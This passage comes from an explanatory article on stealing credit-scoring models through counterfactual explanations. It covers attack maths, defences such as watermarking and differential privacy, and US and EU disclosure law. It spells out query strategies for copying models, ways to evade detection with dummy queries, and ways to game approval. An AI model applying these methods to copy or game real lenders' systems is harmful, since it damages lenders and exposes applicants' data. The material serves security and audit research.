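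A counterfactual adds two facts. It lies on the boundary, and everybody closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the applicant's decision. To test another person, the attacker calculates the highest and lowest score that person could have under any rule consistent with the letters. After the single L1 answer (0.6, 0.8), with a savings weight of 1 and an unknown income weight w, a person's distance above the threshold is

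$$(\text{savings}-0.8)+w\,(\text{income}-0.6),\qquad -1\le w\le 1.$$

For (0.7, 0.6), this lies between −0.3 and −0.1, so the lender will refuse whatever w is. For (0.9, 0.6), it lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so the decision depends on w. With more features and letters, the calculation becomes an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

| Answer to the applicant at (0.6, 0.5) | What remains unknown | Share of the square settled |
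|---|---|---|
| L1: (0.600, 0.800) | Weight of income, from −1 to 1 times that of savings | 58% |
| L-infinity: (0.771, 0.671) | Ratio of the two weights, neither of them negative | 59% |
| L2: (0.744, 0.692) | Nothing | 100% |

The L1 figure rises from 58 to 82 per cent if the attacker also makes the common-sense assumption that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

A two-feature example makes the L1 answer look more revealing than it usually is. With 23 features, the L2 answer still determines every person's decision, but the L1 answer determines a person's decision only if that person differs from the counterfactual more in the changed feature than in the other 22 combined. Fewer than one in a trillion people drawn uniformly from the input space would meet this condition. Real applicants resemble each other more than that, but a lender who uses L1 and sends only a few letters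 still discloses very little. This supports what Wachter and colleagues said about small numbers of counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals with a safety margin

If the toy lender advises an applicant to save 0.80 and the applicant reaches only 0.79, the effort is wasted. A robust counterfactual includes a margin, so the advice still works if the applicant falls slightly short. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023), developed a method that calculates a whole region of such answers for trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. Three of them later worked on the extraction results. Vidal and Ferry mention that a margin can also help when the lender retrains the model, because advice close to the boundary may then fail.

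If the toy lender uses L2 and wants its advice to remain valid despite any shortfall of up to 0.05, it returns (0.774, 0.732) instead of (0.744, 0.692). An attacker who knows the margin recovers the exact counterfactual by moving the returned point 0.05 back towards the applicant.

The lender may also measure the margin differently from the distance. Suppose it minimises the L1 change but requires that applicants still qualify if both features fall short by 0.05. The recommended values must then give a weighted sum of 5 + 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 5.35. The applicants at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5) get savings targets of 0.8875 and 0.7375. The line through these answers has the same slope as the boundary, so the attacker again finds weights of 3 and 4, then subtracts 0.35 from 5.35 to get the threshold of 5.

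Approved applicants complicate this, because their robust counterfactuals lie beyond the boundary on the refused side. The applicant at (0.8, 0.9) would get (0.8, 0.5625), where the sum is 4.65. An attacker who drew a line through this point and (0.6, 0.8875) would conclude that income weighs 1.6 times as much as savings. Otto and colleagues therefore add a label query for each robust counterfactual. In total, they use one counterfactual query and one label query under L2, and p + 1 of each under L1 or L-infinity. They describe the difference as an additional layer of privacy.

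It is a very thin layer. A recourse API returns the decision along with the counterfactual, so the extra labels cost nothing. They aren't even necessary for finding the boundary, because the direction of the advice gives the same information: the service raises savings for one applicant and lowers them for the other, so the two must be on opposite sides. Under L2, moving back towards the applicant works whatever the decision was. (For approved applicants, the formula in Otto and colleagues' theorem moves the threshold the wrong way. With a margin of 0.05 and the applicant at (0.8, 0.9), it gives the toy lender a threshold of 4.5.)

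A secret margin is more of an obstacle. The L2 answer still reveals the weights, but an attacker who mistook (0.774, 0.732) for a boundary point would set the threshold at 5.25 and wrongly refuse 3.9 per cent of the square. Wang and colleagues considered this case in 2022, which is why their lemma needs a pair of counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues need only one because they assume that the overshoot is either zero or known. An attacker who doesn't know the margin therefore needs one more counterfactual or, if the lender explains only refusals, a few label queries at points between the applicant and the counterfactual.

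### Frozen features, whole numbers and inexact answers

The theorems assume that every feature can take any value, that applicants can change all of them, and that the service finds the true optimum. Otto and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations. These assumptions limit the one-query result more than they limit the slower method of collecting boundary points.

Suppose the toy lender uses L2 but never advises anyone to change their income. Its answer to (0.6, 0.5) is then (0.6, 0.8), and an attacker who applied the one-query theorem would wrongly conclude that income has no weight. But this answer is still on the boundary, as is the answer to (0.8, 0.5), which is (0.8, 0.65). These are the same two points that L1 gave, and they determine the rule. More generally, one L2 answer reveals the ratios among the weights of the features that the service allows to change, and each frozen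 feature takes one more query. An attacker can vary even a frozen feature such as age by inventing applicants. With four frozen features out of 23, five queries would be enough.

Limits on a feature's range have a similar effect. An answer at the end of a scale can point in a misleading direction, as it did for the applicant at (1, 0.1), but it is still a valid boundary point.

Features that take only whole numbers or fixed steps are harder to handle. If savings come in steps of 0.1, the two L1 answers become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.7), and the line through them suggests that income weighs half as much as savings. A careful attacker would assume only that the boundary lies somewhere between each answer and the step below it. From these two ranges, the attacker can conclude only that the weight of income is between zero and the weight of savings. More queries could narrow this down, but they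 would no longer guarantee exact recovery.

Inexact searches also remove the guarantee of exact recovery, but the copy can still be accurate. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.5), the point (0.76, 0.69) is a valid answer and only 3.5 per cent farther away than the closest one. Treating it as the closest point under L2 gives weights in the ratio 3.4 to 4 instead of 3 to 4. The copy then misclassifies about 1.3 per cent of the square, so its fidelity on uniform inputs is still nearly 99 per cent after a single query.

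## 2020 to 2026: Countermeasures and what their tests show

The operator of a recourse API can watch for suspicious queries, mark the counterfactuals so that a model trained on them can be recognised later, make them less precise, or stop providing them. Researchers have tested versions of all four measures, though not always against attacks that use counterfactuals. So far, none has both protected the model and left applicants with useful advice.

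### Watching for suspicious queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a monitor that records the distance between each new query from a customer and that customer's nearest earlier query in the same predicted class. In ordinary use these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. The monitor raises an alarm when they no longer do, for example when an attacker submits many slightly altered versions of a few real images.

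An attacker can restore the bell curve by adding dummy queries that contribute nothing to the copy. Against a model that recognises traffic signs, an attack of 6,680 queries needed 41,160 dummies to escape detection. PRADA thus raised the number of queries about sevenfold, which is a respectable result for a defence. But it did badly against attackers who generate their images from scratch. *ES Attack* (2020) tested PRADA on 300,000 synthetic images sent to a model that reads handwritten digits, and PRADA flagged none of them. *D-ADD* (2025) also found PRADA unsuitable for detecting attacks that clone a model using unrelated or generated images.

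All these tests used images, and the attackers received no counterfactuals. Counterfactuals make attacks harder to detect. In many label-only attacks, the attacker has to submit points close to the decision boundary, and those queries look odd. In the 2020 attack, the attacker submits a batch of plausible applicants, and the service returns the points near the boundary as counterfactuals. If the applicants come from the same population as the real ones, the distances between them follow the same distribution, so a test based on distances can't detect the attack.

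Detection is even harder when an attack takes few queries, because a monitor needs a fair number of them to judge the shape of their distribution. One exact L2 counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model. Oksuz and colleagues add that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, which also gets around a limit on queries per customer.

Adaptive attacks should be easier to spot. DualCF sends the service's own counterfactuals back to it, and the Tree Reconstruction Attack queries a series of boxes that tile the input space. An operator who saw one customer query these boxes in turn would have good reason to be suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested a monitor for either pattern.

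### Marking the counterfactuals

*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* proposes CFMark, which shifts each counterfactual slightly so that a model trained on the shifted points can be detected. CFMark moves each feature by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves categories such as occupation unchanged.

The lender chooses the shifts by simulating an attack. It trains one model on marked counterfactuals and another without counterfactuals, then adjusts the shifts in 50 steps to make the first model, but not the second, more confident about the marked points than about the unmarked originals. Another term in the objective keeps the lender's own score for each counterfactual nearly unchanged.

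If the lender later suspects that a competitor's model is a copy, it submits n marked counterfactuals and their unmarked originals to that model and compares the probabilities. The test statistic is

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar d-\tau)}{s_d},$$

where d̄ is the average extra probability that the suspect model gives the marked versions, s_d is the standard deviation of those differences, and τ is a tolerance, usually 0.05. With 100 pairs, an average difference of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.2, T is 3.5. The lender accuses the competitor if a value that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means anything above about 1.7.

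The experiment used 1,800 copied models: 50 for each combination of three attacks, four datasets and three counterfactual generators. The attackers could make at most 128 queries. The 2020 attack and DualCF trained their copies on marked counterfactuals. The third attack used only the target's predictions, so the test should not have flagged its copies. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged models that were trained on marked counterfactuals with the share of models trained on them that the test flagged.

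| Data | DiCE | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Credit card | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| HELOC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Business loans | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The average score is 0.89, but two thirds of the models were extracted copies, so a test that flagged every model would have scored 0.80. Most of the results are well above 0.80, but the business-loan result with Growing Spheres is barely above it, and the credit-card result with C-CHVAE is far below it.

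On the credit-card data with DiCE, an early version of the method wrongly flagged 48 of the 50 "innocent" models, which were themselves copies made without counterfactuals. The final version flagged two or none, depending on one setting. The experiment didn't include models that a competitor had trained honestly on its own customers' data, which are the ones a court would worry about.

On average, the marks made little difference to applicants. The share of valid counterfactuals fell by 1.3 per cent and their distance from the applicant rose by 1.6 per cent. With C-CHVAE on HELOC, however, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 100 to 94 per cent, so about one in 17 applicants who followed the advice would still have been refused.

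The marks also survived attempts to remove them. Detection remained almost perfect after further training, and the test still identified more than three quarters of the copied models after about 60 per cent of each had been pruned. At that level of pruning, the copies also agreed less with the target.

None of this prevents copying. For example, the toy lender might give the applicant at (0.6, 0.5) the marked answer (0.774, 0.672) instead of the exact L2 answer, (0.744, 0.692). An attacker who took the marked answer for the exact one would conclude that the two weights were about equal, when their ratio is actually 3 to 4. The resulting copy would still misclassify only 2.6 per cent of the square of possible applicants.

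The lender also has to find the copy and obtain probabilities from it. It can't get probabilities from a competitor who publishes only decisions, or any output from an applicant who keeps a copy at home to rehearse false applications.

### Counterfactuals from a private generator

Aïvodji and colleagues expected a trade-off in 2020: the more realistic the counterfactuals, the more they would reveal. They mentioned differential privacy as a possible protection but left open how it would affect the explanations. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output of an algorithm. Formally, an algorithm M satisfies it if

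$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

The differential privacy guarantee protects the people in the training data but, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, not the model. A lender could publish every weight of a model trained this way without breaking the guarantee. If the method hinders extraction, that is a side effect of the noise it adds.

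Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, measured that side effect. Their service generated counterfactuals with a neural network trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the first network's output from real records. In the private version, they limited how much any record could influence each training step and added noise. They give the noise settings but no value of ε, so the strength of the formal privacy guarantee is unknown. An attacker can't average the noise away by repeating a query, because the noise is added during training and the finished generator doesn't change.

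The attacker in this study knew nothing about the training data and queried the target with up to 1,000 random inputs. The attacker trained the surrogate by distillation, using the target's probabilities as well as its decisions, which made the attack stronger. With ordinary counterfactuals for the Give Me Some Credit data, distillation reached 82 per cent fidelity in 50 queries, while the 2020 attack needed 300 to do the same.

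The table shows the highest fidelity that Ezzeddine and colleagues report for distillation in each situation, in per cent.

| Data | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals | Ordinary counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 79 | 83 | at least 87 |
| Card fraud | 81 | 82 | at least 90 |
| California housing | 75 | 68 | about 79 |

Private counterfactuals cancelled most of the attacker's advantage, and the effect was larger with few queries. On the credit data, 50 to 200 queries gave the attacker 60 to 75 per cent with private counterfactuals and 83 to 87 per cent with ordinary ones. On the housing data, private counterfactuals were worse for the attacker than none, but an attacker who noticed this could ignore them and get 75 per cent from the predictions alone, which would reduce the protection from 11 percentage points to 4.

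Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the fraud data were fraudulent, so a copy that labelled every transaction legitimate should agree with any sensible target on more than 99 per cent of the raw data. The fraud figures in the table therefore mean that either the test set was much more balanced than the raw data, or every copy did worse than one that always gives the same answer.

Ezzeddine and colleagues assessed how useful the private counterfactuals remained by measuring each one's L1 distance from the query and how much it raised the probability of the desired class.

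| Data | Gain in probability, ordinary | Gain in probability, private | Distance, ordinary | Distance, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.243 | 0.121 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| Card fraud | 0.700 | 0.445 | 35.3 | 10.5 |
| California housing | 0.633 | 0.678 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Only the housing generator remained as effective when made private. On the credit data, the private generator suggested smaller changes, which raised the probability of approval by half as much. An applicant with a 30 per cent probability of approval would end up at about 42 per cent and still be refused. The measures don't include the share of answers that reversed the decision, so part of the protection may come from answers that didn't reverse it and so weren't counterfactuals. The queries were also random points, so the figures are weak evidence about the advice real applicants would get.

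A follow-up study, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025), varied the noise in the generator and also added noise to the target model. On the housing data, with no noise in the target model, fidelity rose from 70 per cent at 50 queries to 80 per cent at 1,000. With the most noise in the generator, it rose from 50 to 72 per cent. That noise also cut the average gain in probability from 0.488 to 0.055, so the lender would have lost nearly 90 per cent of the advice's effect to lower the fidelity of a 1,000-query copy by 8 points.

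Adding noise to the model alone limited the copy to 75 or 76 per cent at the two lower settings, and adding it in both places limited the copy to about 70 per cent. But noise in the model also makes the lender's own decisions worse. On a second dataset, where the model uses brain signals to detect whether someone's eyes are open, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 94 to 85 per cent and the share of positive cases found from 90 to 66 per cent.

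*Explanations Leak* (2026) combines differential privacy with active learning to defend against membership inference, so it doesn't show how well the combination would protect a model from being copied.

### True reasons that reveal less

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents FaithfulDefense, a method that aims to reveal less without adding noise or saying anything false. It works for models made of rules, and it explains refusals with rules instead of counterfactuals. If the model refuses everybody with income below $5,000, the lender might tell a young applicant that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with income below $5,000. This is true, but it covers fewer people than the model's own rule. The method picks the extra conditions that leave the fewest training records covered, and reuses an earlier explanation whenever one fits.

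The tests used three credit datasets, with 2,000 queries chosen in three different ways. On the FICO and German credit data, the attacker's copy usually made more errors than when the lender revealed the full rule, and sometimes the explanations barely helped the attacker. On the third dataset, the countermeasure's benefit was less clear.

This defense also disadvantages the applicant. A 20-year-old who reads the narrow rule may reasonably think a birthday will help, though the model doesn't use age. Zhong and colleagues propose attaching a notice that other reasons may exist, but this doesn't fully correct that impression. The nearest equivalent for counterfactuals is a valid answer well past the decision boundary, which requires the applicant to do more than necessary. Most generators that overshoot the boundary did little to stop clamping or the 2020 attack.

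### Withholding the explanation

A lender could also stop explaining its decisions. Whether this protects the model depends on what an attacker can do without explanations. Magara and colleagues examined this question for LIME and SHAP, two kinds of explanation other than counterfactuals. Both rank features by their influence on a prediction, and LIME also gives the edges of the range, or bin, that each value falls into.

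An ablation study tested the components of Autolycus, an attack that uses the rankings to decide which features to change and the bin edges to decide what values to try. The tests covered 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. Replacing SHAP's ranking with a random choice of features made no detectable difference on average. The ranking's effect was −0.16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.77 to +1.35. LIME's ranking did no better.

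The bin edges helped attackers by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. By default, the edges are quartiles of some background data, and in the 12 combinations where they clearly helped, attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did as well as those who got the edges from the service. For one model of crop data, a single example of each crop was enough. The service's edges had a clear advantage, about 5 points, only when the attacker lacked examples of more than half the classes.

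Withholding the bin edges looked effective against Autolycus, whose fidelity on a logistic model of the crop data fell from 80 to 40 per cent. But CUTPURSE, an attack that Magara and colleagues built to work from predictions alone, computes its own bin edges. It reached 92 per cent on the same model, though it had the target's probabilities, some realistic inputs and a surrogate of the same type as the target. CUTPURSE beat Autolycus by 7.0 points on targets with continuous features but did 2.5 points worse on categorical data.

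A defender who protects counterfactuals should also compare the defence with the best attack that doesn't need the protected information. In Gaikwad's tests on a linear income model, counterfactuals helped most when queries were few. By 1,000 queries, an attacker who chose queries well and saw only decisions had a nearly perfect copy of the model. Adding noise to the scores wouldn't stop that attacker either if the decisions stayed the same. *D-ADD* notes that such noise doesn't hinder someone who uses only the decisions.

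The finding that the service's explanations were replaceable doesn't apply to counterfactuals. An attacker can compute quartiles without contacting the lender, but a counterfactual depends on the lender's decision boundary, which background data doesn't reveal. Without counterfactuals, the attacker needs roughly ten label queries to find each boundary point. Withholding them therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, but it also leaves every refused applicant without advice.

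### Clamping and tree reconstruction

No published defence appears to have been tested against the Counterfactual Clamping Attack or the Tree Reconstruction Attack. CFMark was tested only against the 2020 attack and DualCF, and the private generators were tested against distillation and the 2020 attack. Oksuz and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and list no defence tested against tree reconstruction. The 25 attacks they review do not include clamping.

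Noise would disrupt the tree attack as published, because each cut has to fall on a real split, but an attacker could correct for small shifts with extra label queries. If a service shifts every value by at most 0.05, as CFMark does, the attacker can place each split within an interval of width 0.1. Seven label queries narrow that interval to less than 0.001, provided it contains no other split. A tree with 20 splits would take about 140 extra queries.

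A private generator could weaken a clamping attack by returning points that the target still refuses, since the surrogate would learn not to refuse them. The attacker can catch these points by submitting each answer for a decision, which takes one more query per answer. The attacker can then bisect between the applicant and a valid answer to find a point on the true boundary, and train on that point instead of the one the lender watermarked or blurred. It is unknown whether a watermark would survive this.

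## 2026: What lenders and platforms disclose, and what could be copied from it

Most of the attacks were designed for a recourse API that returns counterfactuals for invented applications. The law doesn't require lenders to provide one. American law requires them to give reasons for a refusal, and European law requires an explanation, which can be a counterfactual but doesn't have to be.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

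Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore doesn't have to disclose any figure that would have won approval.

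The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender can't omit specific reasons because its algorithm is too complicated to explain. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), lenders could tick reasons on the Bureau's sample form only if those reasons were the true ones. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

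The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. This removed the Bureau's interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. It is now more debatable how specific those reasons must be when the model is complex.

A lender may add a counterfactual to its notice, but the counterfactual can't always replace the reasons. The example lender approves applicants when 3·income + 4·savings reaches 5. An applicant with income of 0.35 and savings of 0.9 scores 4.65, and the L1 counterfactual is to raise savings to 0.9875. Under the official commentary, lenders may choose reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified. If those people have average income of 0.7 and average savings of 0.725, the applicant is 1.05 points behind them on income and 0.7 points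 ahead on savings. The principal reason for the refusal is then low income, which the counterfactual doesn't mention.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score when refusing someone to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. The score usually comes from a model that many lenders use, so disclosing it doesn't reveal how this lender combined the score with other information.

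### Explanation and trade secrets in the European Union

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the rating it had used.

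An expert appointed by a Vienna court said the agency should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. This would have given her much of the scoring model without sending any queries. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

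In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the referring court in Vienna might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation, so European law permits counterfactuals but doesn't require them.

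The Court preferred such statements because people can understand them. It didn't consider how much they reveal about the model, which varies widely. For the lender above, an exact L2 counterfactual discloses the same rule as the formula would. A letter that gives only the savings needed for approval fits the Court's description just as well, but discloses only one point on the decision boundary.

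A company can't refuse to explain merely by invoking a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but Lawyers Week reports that the Court concluded the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The company must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A lender could use this procedure to argue that a full counterfactual would give away its model. That argument is strong if the model is linear and the answers are exact, but weak if the lender sends only a single sparse suggestion.

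The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The wording doesn't limit the right to refusals, so an approved applicant could in principle ask for an explanation too. That would help attacks such as DualCF, which require explanations of approvals. But the GDPR's preamble describes a right that people exercise "at reasonable intervals", and hundreds of requests from one person would hardly fit that description.

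### The AI Act's start date

*Article 86*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people another right to explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among the covered uses. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could include a counterfactual with these reasons, but the article doesn't mention one.

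Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when a human makes the final decision with an AI system's help, because the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also entitles consumers to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

A consumer manual from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) said Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act was due to take effect. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that this postponement is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026.

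However, a transitional rule in the amended text (available on EUR-Lex) seems to leave that date with no practical effect. If a high-risk system was in service before the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that. Every credit model in use today predates the start of those rules. On this reading, no private lender has to give an Article 86 explanation before 2 December 2027, and a lender that leaves an older model largely unchanged may not have to give one even then. The rule doesn't mention Article 86 by name, so a court could decide otherwise.

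### Simulators and cloud tools

The closest thing to recourse available to most American consumers is a credit-score simulator. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, offers one that starts from the member's own credit report. The member chooses an action, such as paying down a card, opening a new account or missing a payment, and the simulator estimates the new score. FICO offers a similar tool for its own scores. Users have to search for a good outcome themselves, and the tools estimate a score rather than a lender's decision.

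Someone who knows a lender's cut-off can still use a simulator to find rough counterfactuals. Suppose the lender requires a score of 680 and the member has 665. The member can try larger and larger card repayments until the simulator shows 680. That repayment is a counterfactual for the score requirement, though the lender may also consider income and other things that the simulator leaves out. A member with 700 could instead find how much extra debt would bring the score down to 680.

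Cloud platforms offer more precise tools, but mainly to the people who build models. Microsoft includes DiCE, the generator used in the 2020 attack, in the Responsible AI dashboard of its Azure machine-learning service. Developers can choose the number of counterfactuals, which features may change and the range within which each must stay. Those ranges are the boxes that the Tree Reconstruction Attack needs, although DiCE doesn't search them reliably. Google's What-If Tool finds the most similar record in a loaded dataset that gets a different prediction. Users of both tools normally have access to the model already, so they have no need to steal it.

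Amazon and Google also let customers deploy a model so that each prediction comes with feature attributions, numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered the score. These can reveal as much as counterfactuals. The Shapley value is a common kind of attribution, and for a linear model it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the example lender returned exact Shapley values, raising an applicant's income from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the income attribution by 0.3, so the weight must be 3. Two requests that differ in every feature would reveal all the weights, however many there are. Oksuz and colleagues note that commercial systems generally return approximations, which would make the recovered weights less exact. This method would also require the lender to pass the attributions on to applicants, which no law described above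 requires it to do.

### How the channels compare with what attackers need

The last row of the table describes the service the attacks assume. The row for cloud attributions applies only if the model's owner gives outsiders access.

| Channel | Choice of inputs | Number of queries | Exactness | Decisions explained | Features visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice of refusal | Entries the applicant supplies, often verified | One per application | Reasons without target values | Refusals and other adverse decisions | Usually up to four |
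| GDPR explanation | Same | Occasional requests | Lender chooses the form | Significant automated decisions, favourable or not | Personal data used, but not necessarily their weights |
| Credit-score simulator | Preset changes to the user's own file | Many | Estimated score | Changes in both directions | Those affected by the preset actions |
| Cloud attributions | Free | As many as the caller pays for | Numerical, often approximate | All predictions | All |
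| Counterfactual tool for developers | Free | Limited by computing cost | Approximate, or the nearest record | All predictions | All |
| Recourse API in the attacks | Usually free | Up to the attacker's budget | From approximate to closest possible | Refusals only, or both | All |

A notice that lists reasons for a decision reveals much less than a full counterfactual can. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit. A lender with 23 features can choose four reasons in 8,855 ways, which is about 13 bits, so the reasons give an attacker no more information than about 13 label queries could. A counterfactual that gives new values for all 23 features to three decimal places can carry about 230 bits. If the model is linear and the counterfactual is exactly the nearest one by L2 distance, the attacker can use nearly all of that information.

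In practice, reasons are probably worth much less than 13 queries. Suppose the example lender lists its two reasons in order of importance, using the earlier averages of 0.7 for income and 0.725 for savings. An attacker could hold savings at 0.5 and search for the income at which the order changes, which is 0.4. With savings at 0.6, the order changes at an income of 0.533. A rise of 0.1 in savings therefore offsets a rise of 0.133 in income, so the weights on income and savings are in the ratio 3 to 4. At ten applications per search, this takes 20 applications and still doesn't reveal the threshold. An attacker could instead ignore the reasons and use the same 20 decisions to find two boundary points, which would give the whole rule.

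### Verified applications

An attacker can make up a profile more easily on a self-service form than on a loan application, where the lender may check income against payslips and take the credit history from a credit bureau. Lying on an application can also be a crime.

Suppose the applicant supplies four of the 23 features and the lender gets the other 19 from a bureau. For any one person, those 19 contribute a fixed amount to a linear score. An attacker could vary the applicant's four features, find four boundary points with about 40 label queries, and learn exactly how the four trade off for that person. The attacker could then work out which false entry would get the application approved if the lender doesn't check, but couldn't predict decisions about people with different credit histories.

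Verification is much less useful if the lender sends exact L2 counterfactuals that cover every feature, because an attacker can then copy a linear model from one genuine refusal without inventing any data. The applicant must know the values the lender used, but in Europe they can obtain the personal data among them through the GDPR right of access. The lender could prevent this by never suggesting changes to some features, such as age, because the attacker would then have to find a real applicant of a different age.

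Verification also rules out most of the more elaborate attacks. In DualCF, the attacker submits the counterfactual as a new application, which would require an applicant who really has that income and those savings. The Tree Reconstruction Attack requires an applicant at the centre of every box. Attackers could still use clamping, which trains a surrogate on refusals and their counterfactuals and doesn't depend on chosen queries. If lenders started putting counterfactuals in refusal letters, someone who collected a few hundred letters, along with some plain approvals, could try it. They would also need to know what each applicant had submitted, and would be relying on the lender not having retrained its model in the meantime.

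### What lenders and platforms stand to lose

People who worry about extraction usually mention intellectual property first. Platforms that charge per query, which Dissanayake and Dutta discuss, probably have more to lose than lenders, because a copy replaces the product they sell. A rival lender with a copy of a credit model knows whom the original lender would approve, but not how much the loans earned or who repaid. The rival may also have different costs and risk tolerance. The copy would still help it undercut the original lender on selected borrowers.

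Model extraction can also harm the people whose records are in the training data. Otto and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine extraction with methods that reconstruct those records, a risk that is especially serious for financial and medical models.

Gaming is a separate concern because it often doesn't require a copy of the model. If the example lender tells an applicant that savings of 0.8 would be enough, the applicant could borrow the difference from a relative, put it in the bank for a month and reapply. The savings would pass verification, although the applicant would be no more likely to repay. A copy of the model makes this easier, but the first letter already makes it possible, so limiting each person to one counterfactual wouldn't stop it.

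A lender can reduce this risk by recommending only changes that actually improve the chance of repayment, and by checking that those changes last. For example, paying off a card lowers someone's debt even if they did it to raise their score.

### What applicants and auditors stand to gain

Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applicants who pool their results can also gain privacy. A new applicant can check a reconstructed model first and avoid giving personal information to a lender that would probably refuse them.

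People who share their results give up some privacy, because a letter is of little use for copying the model without the applicant's own figures. Oksuz and colleagues argue that explanation reports are themselves sensitive data, citing an attack that used Shapley values from Google, Microsoft and IBM services to reconstruct customers' private inputs. A website that collected refusal letters would need to protect them like any other financial records, by limiting access, encrypting them, and deleting them once it no longer needed them.

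Auditors have the strongest case for reconstructing a model. A company that explains its own decisions can get the explanation wrong, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria apparently did. An outsider with several people's results can look for contradictions. Suppose the example lender tells the applicant at (0.6, 0.5) that savings of 0.8 would have been enough, then refuses somebody with income of 0.7 and savings of 0.85. If higher income and savings never count against anyone, either the explanation was false or the lender changed its model. The Vienna court's expert proposed that the agency disclose other people's scores to allow a similar check.

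Yadav and colleagues showed that such an auditor can test a linear model with one query if the response includes a counterfactual. They found that other kinds of explanation, such as the path an input takes through a decision tree, helped on average but not necessarily in the worst case. The auditor and the thief use the same information, so a lender that makes its counterfactuals less precise to stop extraction also makes its model harder to audit.

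Data protection authorities don't need to reconstruct a lender's model, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work, including confidential details of the model. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups have no such power. BEUC (2026), the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that without explanations consumers can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. A lender could meet part of that need by giving approved auditors supervised access to its model while sending applicants simpler explanations. That would protect the model better than a public API, but auditors would depend on the lender or a regulator for access.

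### The absence of known thefts

The 13 extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues review are all researchers' experiments, and none documents a competitor or fraudster copying a working lender's model through counterfactuals. The attack on the Google, Microsoft and IBM services involved commercial products, but it used attributions rather than counterfactuals and was meant to recover people's data.

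An American lawsuit, *Compulife Software v. Newman*, shows that people have copied commercial services by querying them, though it involved neither counterfactuals nor a trained model. Compulife sold life insurance quotes from its own database. A hacker working for competitors collected more than 43 million quotes by using a program to request one for every combination of customer details in two postal areas. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote for free.

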